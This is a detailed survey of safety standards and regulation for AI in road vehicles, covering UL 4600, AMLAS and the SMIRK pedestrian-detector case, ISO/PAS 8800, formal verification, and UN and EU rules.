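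UL prescribes no particular method for most of the documents in a safety case, so a formal proof is one possible kind of evidence. An engineer could support a claim about the braking code with a proof that its calculation never overflows, and a claim about the pedestrian detector with test results. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) similarly treats formal verification of learned components as one supporting topic alongside simulation and diverse designs. UL 4600 requires the developer to justify the claim, with or without a proof, whereas IEC 61508 requires a developer at the highest integrity level to justify leaving a proof out.

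### Assessment before and after release

The development team first assesses the technical content of its own safety case. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor can be an employee of the same company, though Koopman encourages using an outside body. The assessor's report states how far the safety case meets the standard but does not reveal the case's contents. UL does not award a certificate, and companies do not have to announce that they conform.

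The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements used to test the safety case after release. In a presentation for Edge Case Research, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list three questions to be checked with these indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the road look as expected. When an indicator crosses its limit, engineers must find the cause and correct the vehicle, the safety case or both.

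An indicator is useful only if someone has worked out which claim it tests. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, from Volkswagen group companies and German universities, found in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that this reasoning often remains implicit, although many examples of indicators have been published. They propose a standard form of argument that links indicators to the safety case, along with further indicators to check that the first ones work as expected.

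UL has revised the standard twice. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists changes to the requirements on safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking, and a new rule that occupants must always be able to get out safely on demand. The third edition, of March 2023, added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). That edition was still the latest on sale in June 2026.

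### AMLAS: building the case for a neural component

UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a safety case but no instructions for writing one. For neural components, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a method with six stages. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK:

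| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Gave the neural component the job of preventing both missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| Requirements | Set numerical limits and inspected them as a group |
| Data | Generated images from 5,028 simulated scenes |
| Learning | Trained a detector and tested it during development |
| Verification | Tested the detector separately on new data |
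| Deployment | Ran the whole braking system in the simulator |

At the requirements stage, engineers translate what the car must do into something they can measure in the network's output. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the car must identify pedestrians near a crossing and locate them correctly, so the box the network draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian.

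The rule is precise, but applying it requires knowing where the pedestrian is in the image. For SMIRK, the simulator recorded which pixels belonged to the pedestrian it drew. Real cameras don't record this, so the developers of a real car would need people to label the images.

AMLAS covers only the neural component. It assumes that the safety requirements for the component are correct and that somebody else has decided how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues therefore warn against using it without standards for the whole system.

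### What SMIRK achieved

The simulator had eight human figures, and each walked or ran through the same 616 scenes. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three of the figures, tested it on two during development and kept three for the final verification. They also moved simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road to see whether the detector mistook them for people.

The checker that rejects unfamiliar images contains a second network, which tries to reproduce the part of the image showing the supposed pedestrian. The second network learned from the training images, so it reproduces unfamiliar objects badly, and the checker rejects a detection if the error is too large. These are the results on the verification data:

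| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per 1,000 images | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections, which can cause ghost braking. The checker solved that problem by rejecting every simple shape, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of images with missed pedestrians within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues accepted this because misses remained under the 7% limit and a human driver can still brake.

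With the checker, SMIRK exceeds the specification's 1% limit on repeated misses. Borg and colleagues evaluated the results against a 3% limit instead and concluded that SMIRK met the requirement. The published safety case contains both limits, one of which may be a mistake.

Borg and colleagues chose testing over formal verification, which they considered less mature for a network as complex as theirs. The safety case states this choice and the reason, so a reader can dispute it.

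They also tested the complete system in 25 scenes with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. SMIRK still met its top-level requirement, which is only to start braking when a collision is imminent. In 13 scenes with simple shapes, it never braked.

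These results apply only to the simulator. The scenes contained almost nothing the detector could mistake for a person apart from the simple shapes, whereas a real road has signposts, bins and shadows. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature.

### A fragment of a safety case

SMIRK's results can serve as evidence in a small example. Borg and colleagues rule out using SMIRK in a real vehicle, so the indicator here is hypothetical:

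| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the roads it is designed for, the component misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| Argument | The component stayed within the limit on images it was not trained on, and those images represent what the car will meet |
| Evidence | A miss rate of 3.2% in verification, and an analysis of the distances, angles and movements in the data |
| Indicator | The miss rate in images from cars on the road |

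Suppose reviewers pick 1,000 encounters with pedestrians within 50 m and examine one image from each. If the component performs as it did in verification, they should find about 32 misses. If its true miss rate were 7%, they would expect 70, and would find 84 or more only about one time in twenty. The company could therefore decide in advance that 84 or more misses would refute the claim.

Fifty misses would be far more than chance could explain at a true rate of 3.2%. They would not refute the claim, but they would undermine the argument that the verification images represent the road, and the engineers should investigate before the miss rate reaches the limit.

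The indicator can miss pedestrians the radar fails to detect, because SMIRK looks for a pedestrian only after its radar has detected an object. In those cases there may be no image for the reviewers to examine, so the company would need another source of evidence, such as crash reports or a second sensor.

### What companies disclose

Companies more often draw on UL 4600 than publicly claim to conform to it. Fratrik and Nneji list Argo AI, Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving division among its industry supporters, but support does not commit a company to following the standard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and notes that it prescribes no overall design process or safety method.

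UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes UL 4600, says Waymo and Aurora later referred to the standard in public documents about their safety cases. It cites them as examples of companies using UL 4600 for guidance rather than certification, and does not name any company that conforms to it. Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, use UL 4600 for the overall safety case and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for parts of it.

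Uber's self-driving division published its safety case framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 came out, and let anyone reuse it. A framework shows how a company organises its argument, but outsiders also need the evidence to judge whether the argument holds. They can instead look at crash figures, such as Waymo's 2025 report that its cars had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Such figures are a better guide to past safety than a description of a safety case, but they don't show whether the company has good reason to expect the same result in a new city or after a software change.

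Companies have legal reasons to keep their evidence private. Borg and colleagues found that SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even though the car existed only in a simulator. To publish the safety case, the project had to remove most information about which partner contributed what.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

A developer writes a safety case to show that its own car is safe. This encourages confirmation bias, because the developer has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once it has enough. The developer can also end up producing documents for their own sake. SMIRK's 34 items of evidence cover only one component of a very limited system.

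Koopman answers the complaint about paperwork by saying that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". This is true of the engineering, but a developer who leaves something out must still argue that it does not matter. UL 4600 has three safeguards against confirmation bias: prompts that raise problems the developer may prefer not to think about, an independent assessor, and indicators that can prove the argument wrong. Nat Beuse, then Uber's head of self-driving safety, argued that the standard forces a company to structure its argument, and that a safety case is a continuing process rather than a stamp of approval.

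SMIRK's published results can be used to test both positions. Borg and colleagues identified children as the group the component handled worst, checked them separately and found the results were within the limits. But most of the children it missed were more than 80 m away, outside the system's design range. Within 80 m, at least 2,591 of the 2,972 misses involved one figure, a male construction worker.

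The checker caused almost all of the failures to detect the worker. Across all distances, the detector missed him in 54 images without the checker and 2,600 with it. For the woman in the same data set, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the checker probably rejected the worker's clothing as unfamiliar. Since every figure went through the same scenes, his miss rate within 50 m works out at about 9%, above the 7% limit. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

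This looks like an oversight rather than an attempt to hide a bad result, because Borg and colleagues published the numbers that show the problem. But the oversight still supports the criticism, because they checked one group, got a reassuring result and concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Auditors checking for completeness and traceability might well have missed the problem too, since every requirement had a result.

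An indicator based on the average miss rate would not have exposed it either. If construction workers made up 1% of the pedestrians a car met, a 9% miss rate for them would raise the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The company would have to track construction workers separately, and it would do so only if a prompt, an assessor or an outside reader had brought the issue to its attention. SMIRK's results are open, so any reader can raise the issue, but UL 4600 does not require a company to publish its own results.

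## ISO/PAS 8800, a car safety standard for AI, 2024–2026

On 13 December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Simkin (2021) had expected it by March 2024. The specification covers series-production vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024). In the introduction, ISO writes that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for achieving an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The specification instead guides each developer in building an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI.

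### What developers have to do

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the requirements and applies them to an example. Hawkins, who also helped write AMLAS, prepared it for the British Standards Institution (BSI). The main duties are:

| Subject | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Refine what the car needs from the AI system into detailed requirements, and trace each one to its source |
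| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology, and limit the harm its errors can do |
| Data | Manage the data sets from collection to maintenance, and analyse how gaps in them could lead to unsafe behaviour |
| Verification and validation | Test the AI components separately and together, with pass or fail criteria for each component test |
| Operation | Plan measures that keep the AI safe after release |
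| Assurance argument | Explain why all this evidence supports the claim that the risk is acceptable |

Developers work on the assurance argument and the safety requirements together from the beginning, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They derive the requirements partly from a definition of the possible inputs and from weaknesses that appear in use. They also consider safety-related properties, such as robustness, that ISO selected from a longer list in its general AI vocabulary. For the period after release, the clause on operation covers collecting data from the road, periodically re-evaluating the argument and, where necessary, retraining and reapproving the AI.

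One stated objective is a "complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements". This is less demanding than a complete specification of the component, because the set can require the component to detect 95% of stop signs without defining what a stop sign looks like.

Developers must also tell the team responsible for the surrounding system about any requirement that the AI does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs. Salay and Czarnecki had read ISO 26262 as treating every failed test as serious, but under ISO/PAS 8800, a detector that fails in thick fog can stay in the design if the rest of the car compensates, for example by not driving in those conditions.

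### The division of work with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

If a neural network misses a pedestrian because a memory fault has corrupted one of its weights, the failure is a malfunction, and the developer follows ISO 26262 as adapted by ISO/PAS 8800. If the network misses the pedestrian while running exactly as trained, the failure is a functional insufficiency, and the developer follows an extended version of the ISO 21448 approach. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how AI errors arise, which developers use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk.

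Some AI systems need only two of the three documents. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to it because the controller does not have to interpret sensor data about its surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) similarly uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for an AI system that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The paper's first step is to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers. The AI model and the AI system around it come under ISO/PAS 8800.

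ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. It relies on engineers having already analyzed hazards for the whole vehicle and passed the resulting safety requirements down to the AI system.

### From a missed stop sign to a test result

Hawkins's example is a neural component that finds traffic signs in camera images. It draws a labelled box around every sign in each image, or frame. Other software combines the results over time and decides what the car should do. If the component misses a stop sign, the car may drive through a junction without stopping. If it reports a stop sign that isn't there, the car may brake and be hit from behind.

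The engineers first use ISO 26262 to decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure for this. They then estimate how many signs the car will pass, how many frames will show each sign, how many detections the decision software needs and how far away the car must start to brake. The result is three safety requirements:

- The component must detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m on the planned path.
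- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten frames a second would have about 58 chances to detect a sign within 80 m. But the frames look alike, and a branch that hides part of the sign may hide it in all of them, so the car could miss the sign every time. That would be practically impossible if the errors in those frames were independent. A component that detected 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and the other sign in none would still meet the 95% requirement.

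If the car passes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss only one sign in 100,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 5,000. A component that completely misses one sign in 20 would miss 250 times as many as allowed. The 95% figure therefore doesn't establish safety without evidence about how errors cluster.

The second requirement is ambiguous, and the writer would have had to choose one meaning to express it in a formal notation. It could mean that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, which at ten frames a second still allows a false detection every ten seconds. It could also mean that the component must never be more than 99% confident in a false detection, which would allow it to be 98% confident that an advertising board is a stop sign.

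#### One score for three requirements

Engineers next turn these into requirements they can use in training and testing. Hawkins combines all three in a common score for object detectors, mean average precision (mAP), which must be at least 0.90. For one type of sign, the score is the area under a curve:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here r is the share of real signs that the component finds, and p is the share of its detections that are correct at that value of r. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

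A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never makes a false detection scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the first safety requirement allows. Hawkins says that engineers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements, which a threshold of 0.90 can't do by itself.

The component must also reach 0.90 across the expected range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that could occur.

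#### The data and the fog test

The data set has about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. Covering each of the 1,728 combinations once in every class would take 74,304 images. Analysis shows that the data set has too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers add artificial ones. They use generative AI for rain and glare, and simple mathematical models for fog.

The engineers want to use the component in Britain, and every sign in the data must exist on British roads, so they remove the German signs that do not. They must also have equal numbers of images for every sign in the British regulations, but removing German signs does not add the missing British ones. To balance the data, they use fewer speed-limit images and merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class.

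The engineers start from a network used in a self-driving truck, train many versions and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. People who did not develop it then prepare new test images, including hard combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen version scores above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

That result does not establish that the component works in every level of fog on the list. The haze settings are values in the program that alters the images, so engineers still have to find out what density of real fog each one represents. Hawkins suggests that if the network fails beyond some level of fog, developers could add safety measures or limit the conditions in which the car may drive.

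The example contains several kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|
| Place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position | Formal specification, but only a partial one |
| Detect stop signs in 95% of frames | Statistical target |
| Reach an mAP of 0.90 in all listed conditions | Statistical target |
| Have equal numbers of images of each sign | Exact rule about the data |
| Use images "sufficiently representative" of the car's camera | Judgement about the data |
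| Define a lifecycle for the data sets | Process requirement |

The distance limit is easy to write as a formula, but as with SMIRK's boxes, engineers can test it only on images for which somebody has recorded the true position. All the numbers come from Hawkins's example. The requirements Hawkins restates from ISO/PAS 8800 contain no numbers, and most concern process or justification.

### The place of formal verification

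ISO/PAS 8800 has separate headings for testing AI components and for virtual and physical testing, but none for formal verification. The text under a heading could still mention formal verification, but none of the requirements that Hawkins restates requires a proof, whereas testing is compulsory. For test cases, developers use an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262, such as boundary value testing, which Salay and colleagues had judged still usable for neural networks.

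The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to other AI standards, such as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a general overview of neural-network robustness. It does not mention the companion standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2, which had come out more than a year earlier. Annex C analyses the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning, and ISO's August 2024 draft includes a section adapting Part 6 of ISO 26262, the software part, which rates formal verification. The annex is informative, so it cannot require a proof.

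A developer can still offer a proof as evidence. Hawkins tests for haze with DeepCert, a method that "provides test and formal verification evidence". A simple model of haze mixes a clear image x with a uniform fog colour c. A property to prove would then be

∀ε ∈ [0, 0.5] : F((1 − ε)x + εc) = F(x)

where ε is the amount of haze and F gives the label. This is a form of local robustness with only one quantity to vary, so a tool has far less to search than if every pixel could change separately. The result that Hawkins reports, however, is a curve of mAP scores, which engineers can obtain by testing. Hawkins does not identify any property that a tool proved.

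The general standards on AI and functional safety follow a similar pattern. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, begins its list of verification problems with the "non-existence of an a priori specification". Its headings on solutions cover data, measurements, system tests and a supervision function (a runtime checker that keeps a system within safe limits), but not proof. An annex examines how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. That part highly recommends formal proof at the highest integrity level.

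TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into classes according to how well existing safety standards fit them. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for Class I. This class could include a model of a well-understood physical relationship, because engineers can compare the model with the known science. ISO/PAS 8800 does not use the classes explicitly.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information rather than requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. BSI describes the series as a guide for developers who build AI into safety functions. According to the ISO/IEC abstract, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and the use of AI to develop safety functions, and it will include requirements on methods and techniques. ISO/IEC does not name formal verification in that abstract, but it does name formal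 methods in the scope of TS 42119-3.

### Driving with a single network

In early 2024, Tesla announced in its release notes that version 12 of its supervised driver-assistance software used a single end-to-end network for city streets. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Salay and colleagues had advised against end-to-end driving in 2017 because such a network has no stable parts for an assessor to examine.

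*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 requires evidence for individual software components. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. Identifying these units is straightforward if one network finds signs and another predicts how pedestrians will move. In an end-to-end network, the only obvious unit may be the whole network.

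Hawkins's stop-sign requirements are hard to apply to an end-to-end network. It outputs steering and speed, so there is no bounding box to compare with the true one and no mAP to calculate. Developers could train the network to draw boxes as well and test those, but a good score would not show that its braking depends on them.

The developers can instead require the car to stop at stop signs. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the earlier limit of one miss in 5,000 signs, they would need to test it on about 15,000 signs without a miss, or 300,000 miles of driving. They might have to repeat this after retraining the network, even if they retrained it only to improve lane changes. If the car had a separate sign detector, they could rerun the detector's tests on stored images.

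One advantage of testing the whole car is that nobody has to justify the step from missed signs per mile to detections per frame. That step can be difficult even when the components are separate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component, and argues that this assumption does not hold for level 3 systems. It proposes statistical methods and finds that they largely apply whether or not a component uses machine learning, though extra care is needed to ensure that a network has not merely fitted its training data.

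Simulation can reduce the amount of test driving. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles* describes virtual tests that expose a lane-keeping system to millions of rare cases overnight. A simulator can give a conventional planner a list of nearby objects, but it must give an end-to-end network realistic camera images that change correctly as the network steers. Errors in those images can affect the whole result.

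#### Monitors, arguments and language models

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes keeping the formal specification outside the network. Its framework, FAME, works like FOCETA's method: it turns safety goals into formal specifications, uses a monitor to check the running system against them, and uses violations to improve the AI or the specification. The paper presents the monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and as support for the monitoring duties in ISO/PAS 8800. This is the paper's own interpretation, and neither standard requires FAME.

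For stop signs, such a monitor could use a map and the car's position to check that the car starts braking in time to stop. It would miss a temporary sign not on the map. To catch one, the monitor would need its own sign detector, and developers would again have to set requirements for a neural component.

Other researchers have focused on the assurance argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes existing argument templates for learned components because developers have to fill them in by hand, which may not scale to systems with many such components. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers explicitly look for reasons their argument might be wrong. For an end-to-end network, one such reason would be that its test routes contained no temporary signs. Recording this in the argument shows an assessor what evidence is missing, but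 the developers still have to gather it.

Large language models add another difficulty because a carmaker may buy the model from a company that did not train it for driving. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) distinguishes upstream assurance, which concerns the model provider, from downstream assurance in the vehicle. It examines value alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. It also examines latency, the time the model takes to respond, which matters because a correct steering command can still cause a crash if it arrives late.

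The paper finds that ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment, and it judges existing solutions incomplete for language models in vehicles. It treats alignment as an upstream problem that carmakers can reduce with downstream measures. A limit on steering delay is easier to specify formally than alignment, because a monitor can check whether each command arrived within, say, 0.1 seconds, while no comparable formula exists for checking whether a model has the right aims.

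### The next editions

ISO is now revising all the main documents:

| Document | Current version | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | ISO registered the first two parts of a full standard on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | ISO marked it for revision on 1 December 2025 and has registered a new project |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, December 2018 | A 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 began on 14 October 2026 |

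Under ISO's six-year limit, the committee has until December 2030 to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into an International Standard or withdraw it. According to ISO, the committee first considered a new two-part PAS but abandoned that plan. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts for the full standard. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Those later parts could contain rules on proofs for small networks, but the scopes of the first two do not mention formal verification.

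ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the vehicle-level work that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. It deals with the whole automated driving system at levels 3 and 4, and has sections on the safety case, on deciding how much risk is acceptable and on deriving safety requirements from that decision. An annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The specification presents many of its methods as examples, so developers still have to choose their own risk limit and justify how they divide it among components.

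The third edition of ISO 26262 could bring machine learning into the older standard. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported plans to adapt Part 6 to machine learning, with publication not expected before 2027. A review confirmed the existing Part 6 in 2024, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018). The ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as qualifying software tools, runs until early January 2027. The draft described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still excludes nominal performance, so ISO 21448 and the new AI standard would continue to cover it.

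## How vehicle regulators dealt with AI, 2020–2026

In June 2020 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted Regulation 157, which included a formula for avoiding collisions. WP.29 agrees on the vehicle rules that the EU, Japan and many other countries apply through type approval. The regulation allowed a car to drive itself in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, at first only up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

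### When the car must avoid a collision

Under the 2020 version of Regulation 157, the automated car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it if

T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and T is the time to collision in seconds (the gap divided by v). T is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second gives the car 0.35 seconds before it brakes.

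At a closing speed of 10 m/s, T must exceed 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m. The automated car must therefore avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in 13 m ahead, but the formula doesn't require it to avoid one that cuts in 11 m ahead. At 15 m/s, the limit rises to 24 m.

The rule also assumes that the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The car therefore has about 1.07 seconds from the first visible movement to the start of braking. A camera network that took 1.5 seconds to recognise a cut-in would make the car fail, even though the formula does not refer to neural components.

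The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 partially specifies how the whole car must behave, and anyone can check a recorded cut-in against it. The regulation requires tests and an audit of the maker's documents, but does not require a proof that the car will satisfy the formula in every cut-in.

The regulation specifies when the car must avoid a pedestrian but does not define "pedestrian". The car must avoid an unobstructed person who crosses at up to 5 km/h, within a stated distance of the middle of the car's path. Track tests use a dummy to represent the pedestrian, but a detector that recognises the dummy may still miss a person in a wheelchair.

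### Three ways to judge the same cut-in

Regulation 157 also includes a model of a competent and careful driver to help authorities decide which crashes a system should have prevented. The modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g.

This driver, the regulation's formula and Mobileye's RSS rules give different distances for the same event. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h, and a vehicle at 24 km/h cuts in after its movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds. The RSS figure uses the cautious values from the earlier example, with braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car:

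| Method | Distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in Regulation 157 | 11.8 m | Above this gap, the automated car must avoid a collision |
| Model driver | 13.8 m | Above this gap, the driver avoids a collision |
| RSS | 58 m | Below this gap, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must respond |

At a gap of 13 m, the formula requires more than the model driver can achieve. The RSS distance is much longer because it allows for hard braking by the vehicle in front, whereas the formula assumes that vehicle keeps its speed. RSS also places the fault with the driver who cut in too closely, while the formula gives the automated car a duty regardless of who is at fault.

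Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used simulated motorway traffic to compare their own Fuzzy Safety Model with RSS and the models in Regulation 157. Their model starts to slow gently as a situation becomes less safe, before there is an emergency. Regulators added it to the regulation's guidance as a second model driver. Such a model can separate preventable from unpreventable crashes only if its reaction time and braking resemble those of the drivers regulators have in mind.

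### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

For vehicles that need no driver, the EU relied less on formulas for single manoeuvres. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It took effect in 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

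Some of its definitions are exact. For example, when a person is crossing the car's path, the time to collision is the distance to the crossing line divided by the car's speed. A car at 10 m/s that is 20 m from the line has two seconds, however fast the person is walking. But the European Commission decided that automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone to be sufficient, so the maker must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

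The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. It gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit, but a maker may justify another measure. As in the SOTIF example, a maker would need to drive about 30 million hours to show that the limit is met, in this case without a death. No maker could do that before approval, so makers have to argue for safety largely from scenarios and simulation.

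An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. A shuttle could injure fewer passengers but more cyclists than the bus it replaces, and still have a lower overall risk. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that simple comparisons with human drivers raise practical problems in certification. It recommends comparing like with like and examining how risks are distributed across the population.

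The EU regulation deals with neural components indirectly. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, such as false and missed detections. These hazards are the subject of ISO 21448, and the regulation brings them into binding law. The manufacturer must also describe the software architecture, the acceptance criteria and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". For a neural component, a truthful description would have to cover training as well as code.

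### Does AI need rules of its own?

In February 2021, Russia proposed that GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated and connected vehicles, should not regulate AI directly. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports in *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) that the Russian expert argued AI is software and therefore a design feature. The expert said that UN vehicle rules should set no requirements for AI's design and that an audit of the maker could deal with the risks.

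The Russian expert also said that the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify. An expert from CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, disputed the word "impossible" and pointed to black-box testing and statistical methods. Both were partly right, because testing can measure how often a detector fails but can't prove that it never will. CLEPA's expert was more worried about cars that keep learning after sale, because each car could start to behave differently from the design an authority had approved.

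In January 2022 France, Germany and the industry commented on a paper that collected the positions so far. At that session the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called for transparency because it wanted consumers to understand the technology, according to GlobalAutoRegs. France was mainly concerned with procedure and suggested that GRVA first inform WP.29 and let it decide what document it wanted.

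In May 2023, CLEPA and OICA, the international association of carmakers, told GRVA that no new rules were necessary because existing regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). They said developers test their software and freeze it before putting it into cars, a practice that an expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised. If a network does not change after approval, an authority can at least be sure that the network it assessed is the one on the road.

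GRVA brought a draft resolution on AI to WP.29 in November 2023, and its status shrank over the next seven months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) traces the steps:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK asked for best practices and a description of how to assess AI. Germany wanted official status for the definitions. Canada wanted more discussion. |
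| March 2024 | GRVA had renamed the text a "guidance document" because it was not mature enough. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it yet, but OICA did. |
| June 2024 | WP.29 adopted the text as "considerations". |

The adopted text recommends that makers validate and assess AI systems before deployment, and that an update to an AI function should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. This would apply if a carmaker retrained its pedestrian detector to recognise people with umbrellas. It is hard to judge whether such a change is significant, because retraining can also change the network's output for images without umbrellas.

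In January 2026, a separate WP.29 group on AI was still working on definitions and collecting use cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada's representative urged experts to talk to industry and not to treat regulation as mature enough.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, leaves type-approved vehicles almost entirely to vehicle law. It lists the EU's type-approval and general vehicle safety regulations in a group of older product laws, and most of the Act does not apply to AI in products covered by those laws.

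The EU AI Act amends the EU's vehicle regulations so that when the Commission writes further vehicle rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Training data, for example, must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The requirements do not include formal verification.

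The maker of a pedestrian detector therefore does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements merely because the detector is a safety component. Those requirements apply only if the Commission includes them in a vehicle rule, and the wording "take into account" allows the Commission to adapt them. For the same reason, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk requirements has little direct effect on carmakers.

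### Two legal instruments, adopted on one day

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators developed two texts with a shared technical basis because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

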